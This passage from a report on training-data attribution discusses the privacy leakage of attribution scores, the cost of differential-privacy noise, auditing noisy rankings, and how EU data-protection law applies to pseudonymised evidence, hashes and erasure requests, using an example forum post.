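A score can also reveal something about other people's records. For instance, if someone else's record is almost identical to Dana's, hers contributes less to the model, so an unexpectedly low score suggests that such a record exists.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Threshold KNN-Shapley*, demonstrated this with Shapley values for small classifiers that label each case by its nearest neighbours. Their attack used these values to guess whether a particular record was in the dataset. The leak was real but usually small. The attack scored between 0.50 and 0.77, depending on the dataset and settings, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

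They then added random noise to achieve differential privacy. The strength of the protection depends on a number called ε. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%, plus a tiny allowance. To test how much the noise reduced the scores' usefulness, they used the noisy scores to find training records with deliberately wrong labels. Adding noise directly to the standard scores made them useless on all three datasets they highlight, with results of 0.49 to 0.50 on the same scale. Their own scoring method depends on only three counts, so it needs far less noise, and it still achieved 0.82 to 0.93.

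That guarantee covers a market in which each person sees only their own score. It protects everyone else's records, but not the record being scored, so it wouldn't cover a file that anyone can download.

Nobody seems to have measured the cost for language models, but a rough calculation suggests that it would be high. TrackStar scores run from −1 to 1, so replacing one document with another could change a score by up to 2. For ε = 1, the usual method would add noise with a standard deviation of

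2 × √2 ≈ 2.8

which is more than the whole range of the scores. A ranking of single documents would be meaningless. Averages would hold up better, because independent errors mostly cancel out. For a group of 50,000 documents, the noise in the average would be only 2.8 / √50,000, or about 0.013. Noise might therefore suit a claim about code or encyclopedia articles in general, but not a claim about Dana's post.

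Even mild noise creates problems for an auditor. In the second ranking of the earlier train example, document C scores 70 and document F scores 65. If the developer added noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each score, F would overtake C about 24% of the time. An auditor who recalculated the scores would also have to accept small mismatches, as with replays on different hardware. The developer could avoid these mismatches by committing to the exact scores and showing them to a trusted auditor.

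### Pseudonymous and anonymous data in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In pseudonymous data, a code replaces the name, and someone keeps the information that links the two. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data, from which nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person. The test takes account of the cost and time of identifying someone and the available technology (Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU on the concepts of pseudonymisation* quotes the wording).

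EU regulators used to say that if an organisation masked the names in part of a dataset but kept the original, the masked part was still personal data, as Privacy Company's *Has pseudonymised personal data lost its data protection?* explains. Since the court case EDPS v SRB, whether the masked part is personal data depends more on who holds it.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. Several people complained that the SRB hadn't told them it would do this, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed. A lower court annulled the EDPS's decision in 2023.

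In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set aside the lower court's ruling and sent the case back. According to the CJEU's *Press Release No 107/25* (2025), a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expressed it. Pseudonymous data aren't always personal data for everyone, because a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anyone. But the SRB's duty to inform people depended on whether the SRB itself could identify them when it collected the comments, regardless of whether Deloitte could.

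The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but its definition of personal data is essentially the same as the GDPR's. Applied to attribution evidence, the reasoning probably leads to these results:

| Item about Dana's post | For the developer | For the public |
|---|---|---|
| Text without her name | Personal data | Personal data if the other details identify her |
| Web address or archive locator | Personal data | Personal data if the page identifies her |
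| Plain hash | Personal data | Probably personal data if a copy of the post is available |
| Salted hash | Personal data while it keeps the text and salt | Probably anonymous while the salt is secret |
| Score without a label | Personal data while it can link the score to the post | Probably anonymous |

Publishing data is harder to defend than sending it to one firm. The law firm Skadden notes in *EU Court Clarifies When Pseudonymised Data Is Not Personal Data* (2025) that data remain personal if the recipient could obtain the means to identify people. A developer can use a contract to stop one consulting firm from trying to identify people, but not everyone on the internet. If an AI agent can identify many forum users for less than $5 each, the developer will struggle to argue that nobody is reasonably likely to do so.

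### Research exemptions and requests for erasure

The GDPR makes some allowances for scientific research, and unlike the copyright exceptions, these can cover privately funded work, so a company may be able to reuse personal data for an attribution study. It still needs a legal basis and safeguards, and it must use data that don't identify people if such data would serve the purpose. Dana's name adds nothing to the claim about medical advice, so printing it would be hard to justify. Her post also describes her health. The GDPR protects health data more strictly, though the rules are looser for details that people have clearly made public themselves.

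Developers who obtain personal data from someone other than the person it describes normally have to tell that person. They are exempt if this would take disproportionate effort. That argument is plausible for millions of web pages but weak for the ten authors whose posts appear in a paper.

People can also ask an organisation to erase their data. A researcher may refuse only if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one post from an online demo would rarely do that. If the developer has made the data public, it must take reasonable steps to tell others who are using the data about the request. It can't recall copies that readers have already downloaded, as LAION found with its old lists of links.

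Salted hashes make erasure much easier. If Dana asks the developer to delete her post, the developer can destroy the text and its salts without changing the Merkle root. Nobody could then test a guess about the post against its hash, and every other document's proof would still work. The developer could keep the rank and score in its published file, with a note that it had erased the text at the author's request.

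Once the developer deletes the text of Dana's post, no auditor can check it again, so the developer should first ask Dana whether a trusted auditor may see it. If the post is evidence in a lawsuit, the GDPR's exception for legal claims may allow the developer to keep it until the case ends.
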